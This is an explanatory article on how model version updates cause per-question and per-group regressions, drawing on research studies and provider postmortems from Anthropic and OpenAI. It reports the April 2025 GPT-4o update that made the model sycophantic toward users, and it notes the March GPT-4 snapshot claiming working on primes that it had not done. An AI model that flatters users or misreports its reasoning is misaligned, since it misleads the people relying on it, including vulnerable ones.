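|---|---:|---:|
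| Old version | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Candidate A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Candidate B | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The older approach picks A, because A's highest loss is 0.40 and B's is 0.45. The group-referenced method picks B, because A raises the loss on other messages by 0.10 and B raises no group's loss. This method protects the performance each group already has, but a group that the old version served badly may stay badly served.

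Bertran and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images, including the CelebA face photographs. They trained an old model on 40% of the data, then added all the remaining images of one group, which changed the mix of groups. On CelebA, they started from an old model already trained to do well on its worst group. An ordinary update then lowered the hardest-hit group's accuracy by 48.3 percentage points on average, while the group-referenced update lowered it by 1.7.

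The first figure is larger than the drop an update normally causes. Most of the fall comes from dropping the special training, since an ordinary old model scored only 37% on its worst group. Updating that ordinary model produced losses of 4.7 and 1.5 points. Across three datasets and two kinds of old model, the group-referenced method had the smallest loss for the hardest-hit group in four of six comparisons, but it never prevented a loss entirely. A variant that compared individual images instead of groups often did little better than an ordinary update, because avoiding flips on the training images didn't carry over well to new ones.

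The method requires group labels and control over training. A deployer can still use its comparison by checking each group's new score against that group's old score.

### Predicting which answers will flip

A deployer that knew which answers an update was likely to make worse could send those requests to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for measurements that would predict which answers get worse. They studied five updates between open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, Qwen 2 to 2.5, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger.

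Each version answered every question once at temperature 0. Two of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two are maths (GSM8K and the harder MATH), and two ask for short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). The update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 raised accuracy on all six, but the share of correct answers it lost varied widely:

| Benchmark | Accuracy gain, points | Old correct answers | Negative flips | Share lost |
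|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| GPQA | 4.5 | 147 | 61 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH | 7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval | 1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
| MBPP | 2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

As a share of all 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the 365 flips come to only 12.2%.

Sheng and Lu compared seven kinds of signal. The first three describe a single version, and the rest compare the two:

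| Signal | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How probable the model found its own answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Logit margin | Gap between the scores of the top two options | Scores for the options |
| Attention entropy | How widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt | Internal attention weights |
| Output divergence | How much the versions' probabilities for the options differ | Option probabilities from both versions |
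| Likelihood drift | How differently the versions rate the same written answer | Both versions' probabilities for a fixed text |
| Token divergence | How much their predictions differ at each step of an answer | Probabilities of the likeliest 50 tokens at every step |
| Representation drift | How much their internal representations of a text differ | Internal states of both versions |

Suppose the new version writes an answer and gives each token a probability of 80%, while the old version would have given each token 40%. The likelihood drift is ln(0.8 / 0.4), or about 0.69. A high value means the new version has moved towards an answer that the old version would have given a lower probability.

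A signal can look useful only because it repeats what confidence already shows. To rule this out, Sheng and Lu used an added-value test. They compared a simple statistical model that predicts flips from the new version's confidence with one that also uses the signal. They fitted each model on four-fifths of the cases, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every fifth had served as the test. The added value is the difference in AUC between the two models, where AUC measures how well the risk scores rank negative flips above answers that stayed right.

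On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, and most other signals added little. Output divergence added 0.13 to 0.18, but Sheng and Lu treat it separately because it comes close to measuring the outcome itself. If the old answer was right, any change to a different option is a negative flip.

On MATH, likelihood drift on the new version's answer added 0.055 to 0.079 for three updates and almost nothing for the other two. On MBPP, it helped for four of the five updates. On HumanEval, its effect ranged from −0.112 to +0.215, but these figures are unreliable because each update had only 10 to 17 flips. Combining signals seldom beat using the best single one, and no signal was best for every task or every update.

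Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the type of answer explains part of this. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so confidence in that decision is informative, whereas a program can read fluently and still fail because of one line. Low confidence in the old version identified flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but poorly on the programming tasks, so flips weren't just the questions that were hard for the old version.

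The added-value test considers only questions that the old version got right, but a deployer usually can't know whether the old version would have answered a live request correctly. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, the AUC of confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Many low-confidence answers are wrong in both versions, so they look risky but aren't flips.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. For Gemma on HumanEval, a signal comparing the two versions caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For Llama on MBPP, likelihood drift caught 31% but left accuracy unchanged, because switching back also lost correct new answers. They chose these signals after seeing which worked, so a deployer choosing in advance should expect weaker results.

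A deployer on a closed endpoint can't compute most of these signals. Sheng and Lu excluded closed models because they don't expose their internal states, attention weights or raw scores. If an endpoint returns probabilities for the tokens it writes, the charity could still calculate confidence. Those probabilities aren't enough to calculate likelihood drift, because each version has to score text that the other may have written. Sending requests back to the old version works only until the provider retires it.

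### Separating real change from chance

Counting flips from one run of each version mixes real changes with run-to-run randomness, so some negative flips appear even without an update. A single pair of runs can also miss a real loss. If the success rate on a question falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of seeing a negative flip is only 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%.

One answer to this problem is to ask each question several times and compare success rates. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted a formula from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which tests whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, it is:

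RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S, where S = √(E_old² + E_new²)

Here p is the share of runs that gave the right answer. E is the measurement error of each version, equal to the spread of p across questions times √(1 − r). The reliability r is close to 1 if the two halves of the runs give nearly the same results. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

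Cacioli asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, repeating each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with the newer model reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. In law, it got worse on more questions than it improved on. The same happened in physics from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

For Llama, Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature 0. The single runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index counted as changed. They showed a change on 329 questions, of which the index counted 83 (25%) as noise. The abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but those 83 are only about 5% of the unchanged questions.

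The index probably counts too much noise as change. It uses one error margin for all questions, and the many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong make that margin small. For Llama, S is 0.085, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten is enough to count. But if a model's true success rate on a question is 50%, then even without an update, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. In Cacioli's own check, the number of deteriorations for Qwen was also within the range that chance could produce.

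Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give stronger evidence, and from closed models. They asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, through the company's public endpoint. They counted a change as reliable only if it passed a significance test and moved the success rate by at least 20 points. When they shuffled the individual answers between versions at random, no question passed in at least 95% of the shuffles. The questions covered specialist knowledge (SuperGPQA), hard maths (Omni-MATH) and following precise instructions (IFBench):

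| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy, points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Real losses therefore occur even when the average rises. Xu and Wu avoided benchmarks on which the models were almost always right or almost always wrong, so easier tasks would probably show fewer changes.

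They also picked one run per question at random to simulate a single comparison, which showed 175 negative flips across the three possible updates between the models. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and eight were on questions that had reliably improved. The single comparison also missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. A negative flip from one run justifies asking the question again, but it is too weak a reason to reject an update.

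The size of a regression also depends on how strictly someone marks the answers. The fall on IFBench shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A volunteer reading the answers might not notice such differences, but software that expects an exact format could fail.

If a language model marks the answers, its randomness and updates can affect the scores too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends marking answers repeatedly, because scores from a single call don't separate changes in the marker from chance.

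More runs don't make up for too few questions. From GPT-5.4 to 5.5, accuracy on the 57 medical questions in SuperGPQA fell by 3.2 points while accuracy on the whole benchmark improved. Fifty runs measure the change on those questions precisely, but another 57 medical questions might show a different result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which more runs reduce, from data noise, which only more questions reduce. If the charity ran four Somali messages 50 times each, it would still learn very little about the other Somali messages it receives.

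## Two measured updates from 2023: GPT-4 and a toxic-comment classifier

In 2023, researchers measured two updates to OpenAI models on which many organisations had already built services. One replaced the March snapshot of GPT-4 with a June snapshot. In the other, users of an older model, text-davinci-003, had to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct before January 2024. OpenAI later set a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for that model too.

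The GPT-4 study set off a public argument about whether the model was getting worse. On 20 July 2023, the day after Fortune magazine reported the study's results, OpenAI extended support for the March snapshots from September 2023 to at least June 2024. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company attributed the extension to customer feedback and did not mention the study. It also said it would not change a pinned model in ways that affect the output, a claim other researchers later tested on a pinned snapshot. The study of text-davinci-003 mainly influenced research. It argued that deployers should test subgroups of the test data (slices) instead of relying on single cases or the overall average.

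### The March and June versions of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep random variation low. The final version of the paper covers eight tasks, with these results for GPT-4:

| Task | What counts as success | March | June |
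|---|---|---:|---:|
| Telling primes from composites | Right answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Right answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Any opinion given | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing short programs | Runs as delivered and passes tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
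| US medical licensing exam | Right answer | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. A lower figure is better on sensitive questions, because the researchers chose questions that a model should not answer directly.

Random variation between runs explains little of such large changes. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The updates moved the two models in opposite directions on primes, where GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

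On the two number tasks, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step before answering. The March version of GPT-4 did so, and its replies about primes averaged 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged four characters, the length of "[No]". The instruction raised the March version's accuracy on primes from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's accuracy was about 50% with or without it.

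The effect of this instruction was even clearer on the happy numbers task. Without it, the March version was right 27.0% of the time and the June version 32.0%. The June version did far worse than the March version only when the prompt asked the model to show its working, because it no longer wrote any.

### Programs that stopped running

Chen and colleagues tested programming with 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests, and asked GPT-4 for only the code. The June version nevertheless put a line with three backquotes and the word "python" before its code, and three more backquotes after it. Chat windows use these marks to display text as code, but they aren't valid Python, so LeetCode rejected the programs.

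When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. The added formatting therefore explains the whole fall from 52% to 10%. The code itself may have improved, but the gain of nine problems out of 50 could be chance.

After the update, a deployer that ran the model's replies directly would have gone from 26 working programs to five, a serious behavioural regression. A deployer that already stripped the marks would have seen no fall and possibly an improvement. Once someone had found the problem, a few lines of software would fix it.

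Formatting can also make an update look better than it is. The March version scored low on questions that need several searches partly because the software could only parse replies in a fixed format. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the software couldn't parse the reply and returned an error.

A strict test can score a trivial change as a near-total failure. When GPT-4 was prompted to answer with "yes or no in squared brackets", its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June because the new version wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter. The capital would not matter to a person reading the answers, but a program that looks for "[yes]" would miss nearly every reply.

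### A test made only of primes

In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers in the primality test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which the Fortune headline of Confino (2023), *Over just a few months ...*, rounded to 98% and 2%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always labelled them prime, while the June version almost always labelled them composite. If every question on a test has the same right answer, a model that always gives one answer scores 100% or 0%, regardless of its ability in the subject. They also found that the March version often showed working it hadn't done. For 19,997, it listed the possible factors and reported that none of them divided the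 number, without doing any of the divisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Providers regularly adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that can bring out or suppress a capability. They concluded that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

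Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to the final version of the paper. The March version got 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites right. The June version got 2.4% and 99.8%. These four figures are enough to work out the result for any mix of numbers. If p is the share of primes in the test:

accuracy = p × accuracy on primes + (1 − p) × accuracy on composites

| Primes in the test | March | June | Change, points |
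|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100%, as in the first version | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| 50%, as in the final version | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| 11%, as among all numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 |
| None | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 |

The update looks like a collapse in the first row and a clear improvement in the last, although each version behaves the same way in all four. The two versions tie when about 24% of the numbers are prime. Primes and composites are subgroups of the test set, and the chosen mix determines whether the update looks better or worse overall.

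The charity could make the same mistake with questions about appeals. A new version that told everyone they were too late to appeal would score zero if every test message came from someone who still had time, and 100% if every message came from someone who had missed the deadline.

Narayanan and Kapoor went further and called all the models "equally awful" at the task. That holds for their own composites, which they made harder by excluding any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that labelled these numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the same as the March version. The paper's examples fit this explanation. The March version's answers correctly labelled 16,450 and 9,175 composite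 but included the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. That version may have used little more than the last digit to identify primes, but the June version's answers didn't reflect even the last digit.

This leaves open whether the June version could still do what the March version did. It scored about 50% with each of the two prompts Chen and colleagues compared, but two prompts are too few to show that a model has lost an ability. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability.

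The two kinds of loss can feel much the same to a deployer at first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in behaviour can break a working product, and that knowing a new prompt might fix it is little comfort. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". Without release notes, a deployer had no hint of which prompts to check.

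### A forced move to a new model

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) studied a task closer to everyday business use, deciding whether a comment is toxic. OpenAI had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire its older models, so deployers still using text-davinci-003 had to switch models.

The researchers used two sets of data. One contained 1,000 comments from Civil Comments, an online commenting platform, of which 41 were toxic. The other contained 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, of which 74 were toxic. They tried four prompts at temperature 0. These are the accuracies before and after the forced move:

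| Prompt | Civil Comments, old → new | GitHub, old → new |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short instruction, then the text | 86.2% → 68.8% | 65.5% → 63.8% |
| The text, then a short instruction | 81.4% → 51.8% | 67.2% → 79.3% |
| Detailed description of toxicity | 93.8% → 73.3% | 64.4% → 77.0% |
| Short instruction and two examples | 93.3% → 82.0% | 65.5% → 79.3% |

Accuracy on Civil Comments fell with all four prompts, by an average of 19.7 points. On GitHub it rose with three of them, and the average gain was 9.2 points.

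The update also changed which prompt was best. With the old model, the detailed description did best on Civil Comments, though it beat the prompt with two examples by only five comments in 1,000. With the new model, a deployer that kept the detailed description would have had 267 mistakes per 1,000 comments, compared with 180 for the prompt with two examples.

The mix of cases probably matters here too. Only 41 of the 1,000 Civil Comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would score 95.9%, higher than any model in the study with any prompt. With the detailed prompt, the old model made 62 mistakes and the new model made 267. At most 41 of the new model's mistakes can be toxic comments it missed, so it got at least 226 harmless ones wrong. A model that had become more likely to call text toxic would do badly on such data and could do better on GitHub, where 43% of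 the discussions were toxic. This looks like another change in a model's default answer, though accuracy alone can't confirm it.

The previous update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, had the opposite effect, raising average accuracy by 11.8 points on Civil Comments and lowering it by 16.8 points on GitHub. Ma and colleagues suspect the cause was a new training method based on people's ratings of the model's answers.

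### Which comments got worse

Ma and colleagues also compared every pair among five GPT-3.5 models, which gave ten possible updates. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Over half of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task. Anyone using the alias gpt-3.5-turbo got one of these updates automatically when OpenAI moved the alias from the March to the June 2023 snapshot. Accuracy on Civil Comments then fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the two examples.

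Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. One might expect these to be borderline comments, so the researchers measured how sure each model was. They ran each text 20 times at temperature 0.7 and calculated the entropy of the labels:

E = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of runs that gave label i. If all 20 runs agree, E is 0. If they split evenly between two labels, E is about 0.69. Texts whose label changed had higher entropy on average, but 63.8% of the regressions had an entropy of exactly 0. Checking for disagreement between repeated runs would therefore have missed most of these regressions.

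On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were toxic discussions that a model had previously caught. For a moderator, that means more abuse getting through. An earlier study had labelled what these discussions were about, so the researchers could look more closely:

| Kind of toxic discussion | Share of all toxic discussions | Share of toxic regressions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Triggered by politics | 25.7% | 33.3% |
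| Aimed at someone's code | 21.6% | 33.3% |
| Severe | 54.1% | 66.7% |

All three kinds appear more often among the regressions, but the evidence is weak. Only 19 discussions were about politics and 16 were aimed at code. The regression shares are also exact thirds, which as few as nine discussions could produce. These results are a good reason to collect more political and code-related cases, but they don't show that the updates harmed those groups in particular.

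### Why ordinary regression tests don't carry over

Software developers have long used regression tests, which check after each change that everything that used to work still does. In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a bug. Ma and colleagues argue that requiring every test to pass is unworkable for a language model, because almost every update makes some answers worse. If each correct answer had a 10.9% chance of becoming wrong, independently of the others, then even with only 20 test cases, a deployer that allowed no regressions would reject about 90% of updates.

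The overall average is too coarse to detect regressions in small subgroups, so Ma and colleagues propose testing slices of the data. A test fails only when a slice's score changes by more than a set amount. The charity could treat its Somali housing messages as one slice and decide how large a fall it would accept. The GitHub data came with topic and severity labels. For data without such labels, Ma and colleagues suggest adapting methods that discover subgroups automatically.

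Ordinary regression tests also depend on the same program giving the same result each time. Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the program, and they try to fix or remove it. With a language model, some flakiness is unavoidable. Ma and colleagues call for statistical tests that allow for it without needing very many runs.

Finally, a deployer has to track its prompt as well as the model. The best prompt can change with an update, so a score applies to a specific prompt and model version. Ma and colleagues recommend keeping old prompts, since a rejected prompt may suit the next model.

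Newer models still show this dependence on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. When the prompt asked directly for a grade, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one test set. When the prompt had the model check the passage against a list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Across two test sets, 28.0% of judgements with the direct prompt were negative flips. The paper describes this as over a quarter of the old model's correct judgements, but its figures are consistent only if 28.0% is a share of all judgements, which means the new model got wrong nearly half of what the old one had got right.

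In *What Prompts Don't Say*, a study from Kästner's group, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 requirements for three tasks, such as warning travellers about the weather. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, then measured how often the answers met each requirement, stated or not. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But across updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement to be easy to skim.

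Replying in the language of the message may be such an unstated requirement for the charity. It is easy to add to the prompt, but a deployer can't protect itself by writing down everything it wants. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as they added more requirements to a single prompt.

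## Regressions that providers' own tests missed

Providers test an update far more thoroughly than most deployers could. They run it on benchmarks, ask staff to try it and often release it to a small share of users first. On three occasions between April 2025 and April 2026, changes that had passed such checks at OpenAI or Anthropic made answers worse, and complaints from users were the first clear sign. Outsiders who compare two snapshots see only the answers, but both companies later published detailed explanations of what went wrong inside the service, which requests it affected and why their tests missed the problem.

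### Anthropic, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In August 2025, three unrelated faults entered this system within three weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

| Fault | Began | Models | Fix or rollback |
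|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error began while Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens. Its routing software started sending some short requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. For customers using the same model through Amazon, the share peaked at 0.18%.

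Some users encountered the fault repeatedly because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the first one. Suppose 100 people each send ten messages, and 1% of all messages go to a faulty server. If the router picked a server separately for each message, about ten people would get one bad reply each. If every conversation stayed on its first server, one person would get ten bad replies and 99 would get none, though the average would be the same.

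An error that affects a small share of traffic can still affect many users. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who started 45 conversations would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the stray characters. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

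The token-selection fault was harder to trace. Before the serving software picks a token at random, it ranks tokens by probability and discards the unlikely ones. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler that translates it for the TPU converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then produce different rankings, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. Batch sizes vary with demand, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

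Anthropic says its tests missed these faults because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still end well. The company also didn't run its evaluations continuously on the live servers, where the routing error occurred. If the wrong servers spoiled a quarter of their answers, a benchmark run on live traffic would have lost 0.2 points at the initial rate of misrouting, too little to notice, and 4 points in the worst hour.

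Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual level of criticism until they persisted. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't at first connect them with that day's change to the load balancing. The 9 September entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, gave dates for two of the faults and put the routing error at "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the figures of 16% of requests and 30% of Claude Code users about a week later. Pinning a snapshot would not have protected a deployer, because the faults were in the serving system, not the weights.

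### Anthropic, March to April 2026

In the next incident, three changes made answers worse in Claude Code and two related products, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The incident did not affect the API, the interface through which a deployer's software reaches an endpoint. Anthropic chooses the default settings, writes the system prompt and manages the conversation history in the three products, while API customers largely do this themselves.

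On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence, but judged the much shorter waits worth it. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Users who wanted quick, small edits may not have considered the change a regression.

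A bug that began on 26 March affected only people who took long breaks. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has access to the reasons for its earlier steps. Anthropic's servers also store the processed history in a cache for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. The cached copy would be gone after an hour's break, so Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once at that point to save money for returning users. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The repeated clearing also prevented the servers from reusing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

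Someone who finished a task in one sitting would not trigger this bug, nor would an automated test that ran without an hour's pause. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. Staff who tried the public version mostly missed the bug because an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

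On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps where it runs a program or opens a file) and to 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. In a later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

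Anthropic did not publish what share of traffic any of the three changes affected. A deployer that tested the model through the API in those weeks would have found nothing wrong, even if its own programmers were struggling with Claude Code.

### OpenAI, April 2025

OpenAI's incident came from training. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update went to ChatGPT users generally, when 500 million people used the service each week.

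OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the mechanism. In the final stage of training, software scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

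Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence from three sources:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings and habits with those of other users, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some said that it "felt" slightly off.

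OpenAI launched the update based on the A/B tests and later called this the wrong decision. By its account, the testers worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

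The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem. They measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just taught the model to earn. They also averaged over all users, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it wasn't focusing on people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a later company estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be seven people, too few to noticeably affect the average even if the update harmed them all.

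OpenAI rolled back to an update from late March that was also flawed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A test that compared each new version only with the one before it would have used the March behaviour as its baseline.

### Subgroups defined by infrastructure and habits

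In the two Anthropic incidents, the harm depended on the length of the input, the type of chip, the cloud service or the length of a user's break. Breaking down results by age, sex or language would not have revealed the affected subgroups. If the charity had used Sonnet 4 in August 2025, and its Somali and English messages were of similar length, messages in both languages would have gone to the wrong servers at about the same rate. The scores for both languages would have fallen together, leaving no gap to investigate.

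A bug that affects a technical subgroup can also be mistaken for a regression in a demographic one. Suppose the charity's own software had a bug like the one in Claude Code, and Somali speakers more often replied after a long break, perhaps because they waited for a relative to help. Accuracy on Somali conversations would fall, and the charity might conclude that the model's Somali had got worse. Comparing Somali conversations with and without a long break would reveal the real cause. The charity can record breaks, input lengths and settings, but it can't normally see which chip or server handled a message.

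After users of its programming tool Codex complained in autumn 2025, OpenAI searched directly for subgroups defined by technical features. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team trained statistical models to relate user retention to software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and other features of users' requests. The results gave some support to tests in which certain older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed those machines. The team also found that quality fell as Codex repeatedly replaced a long conversation with a summary to save space, and that a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions.

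This search still missed a fault, introduced in a Codex release of 1 October 2025, that appeared only on computers with certain configurations and produced no obvious error message. Fitch, an outside developer, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the cause was reported on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release.

### Complaints as a way to detect regressions

OpenAI acted on the sycophancy complaints within three days, while Anthropic took weeks in both of its incidents. This is probably partly because flattery is visible in a single reply and OpenAI's update reached its users almost at once. Anthropic's faults affected different people at different times, so users' descriptions of them didn't match.

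Complaints also include many false alarms. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison thought the stray-character fault of August 2025 was notable because reports of declining quality are so often unfounded. The Codex team found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

Even careful measurements by users can mislead. In 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that the model had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), her findings closely fit the confirmed causes, though Anthropic's report doesn't verify all of them. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, told the writer of one detailed analysis that a setting which hid the model's reasoning from the screen didn't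 affect the reasoning. Anyone who measured reasoning by what the program displayed could have mistaken the effect of this setting for a drop in reasoning.

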